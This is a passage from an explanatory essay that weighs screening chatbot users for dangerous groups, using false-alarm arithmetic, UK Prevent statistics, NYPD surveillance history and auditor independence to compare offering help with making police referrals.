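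Screening could also make people stop confiding in anyone, and a system that discourages relatives from speaking would lose some of its best sources of information. Home Office statistics show that total Prevent referrals rose by 27% in the year to March 2025, but referrals from friends and family fell by 7% and those from the community fell by 25%. The statistics don't show why these referrals fell, and fear of the police is only one possible reason.

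A police visit can be dangerous for someone in crisis. Some people with delusions already believe someone is persecuting them, and officers at the door would seem to prove them right. A group that expects persecution may react violently, as happened at Waco.

### How much safeguards would help

Defenders of screening can reply that it should look for conduct instead of belief. Suppose a filter flags only people who say they intend to hurt someone or are visibly helping to prepare an attack. It might catch half of the dangerous members and wrongly flag only one other person in 100,000. After the same human review, just under 50 true cases and about 100 false ones would remain, so about a third would be real, which is a very large improvement. But the filter would find people later, and it would miss a member whose only role is to rent the van.

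New York had a rule of this kind before it created the Demographics Unit. According to the NYCLU's *NYPD Testimony on Muslim Surveillance Operation Highlights Futility of Spying*, a 1985 court settlement allowed the police to investigate political and religious groups only if they had "specific information" linking the group to a crime. A judge loosened the restrictions in 2003 at the department's request. The public learned of the unit only when the Associated Press exposed it in 2011. Two lawsuits, one with plaintiffs represented by the ACLU, later ended in settlements that put a civilian representative on the committee that reviews such investigations. A rule about conduct is much less useful if only the police know whether they are following it.

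Graded responses would leave the number of false alarms unchanged but reduce the harm each one does. The Home Office's *Prevent Thresholds Review* (2025) describes six decision points, with stricter tests as a case proceeds. But a Prevent referral goes to the police from the start. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) stresses that a referral does not lead to a criminal record, but the police also keep records on people without convictions. Rights & Security International objects to long-lasting police records about people whom nobody has shown to be committing a crime. One father, whose account appears in Prevent Watch's *Referred for No Ideology?*, took just over a year to confirm that data about his 10-year-old son had been removed. The boy had been reported over an essay on Palestine.

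A right to a quick appeal would have helped that father. But users can't appeal if they never learn that a company has reported them, and someone in the middle of a delusion may be unable to make a sensible case. An appeal also comes too late to prevent a frightening visit.

Outside auditors could easily measure false alarms. If they investigated 300 people chosen at random from the reviewers' list of about 10,000, they would expect to find only about three dangerous ones, and could report that the system was failing. But they would have almost no chance of finding the six dangerous people whom the filter or reviewers had missed among a billion users.

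The auditors would need real independence. The National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, criticised the Home Office for doing too little about the growing pressure on Prevent. The programme also has an Independent Prevent Commissioner, but the Home Office writes the commissioner's terms of reference. Prevent Watch's *The Home Office marks its own homework* (2026) argues that the latest terms do not make the commissioner independent. Prevent Watch is a longstanding critic of the programme, but its objection would apply equally to an AI company that appointed its own auditor.

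### An offer of help and a police referral

How sure a reviewer needs to be depends on what happens to a person who turns out to be harmless. Suppose that one correct offer of help does as much good as 500 mistaken offers do harm. An offer is then worth making if the chance that the case is real exceeds 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. If one correct police referral does as much good as 50 mistaken ones do harm, the threshold rises to 1 in 51, or about 2%. Both ratios are invented, but they show how the same evidence can justify offering help but not calling the police.

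| Evidence from the examples | Chance that the case is real | Offer help? | Call the police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0.01% | No | No |
| Checklist applied to a community | 0.08% | No | No |
| Filter and human review | 0.9% | Yes | No |
| Conduct-based filter and human review | About 32% | Yes | Yes |

The ratios are moral judgements that arithmetic can't settle. Someone who would accept 200 mistaken police referrals for each correct one would set the threshold at about 0.5% and send the police to all 10,000 people on the reviewers' list. That isn't absurd if an attack could kill dozens of people, but officers would visit about 106 harmless people for every dangerous one and might well stop taking the referrals seriously.

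Prevent's official guidance, which the Home Office quotes in its review of thresholds, treats a needless referral as a much smaller mistake than missing someone who needs support. This is sensible if a mistaken referral does little more harm than a mistaken offer of help, which critics dispute. About 44% of the people in adopted cases in the latest year did not consent to support, and when someone refuses, the police manage any terrorism risk that remains. An offer does less harm if the person can decline it without attracting more police attention. If a chatbot user who has threatened nobody declines, there should normally be no further action.

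Even professionals disagree about helping people who haven't asked for it. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* surveyed Italian psychologists on whether it was acceptable to give psychological treatment to members of abusive groups who had not explicitly sought it. About 46% considered it acceptable or highly acceptable, while 36% considered it unacceptable or only slightly acceptable. Offering a conversation is much less intrusive than treatment, so it should be easier to defend. The offer may also be more welcome from a doctor or a former believer than from the AI company, which some followers believe is imprisoning an AI they consider a friend.
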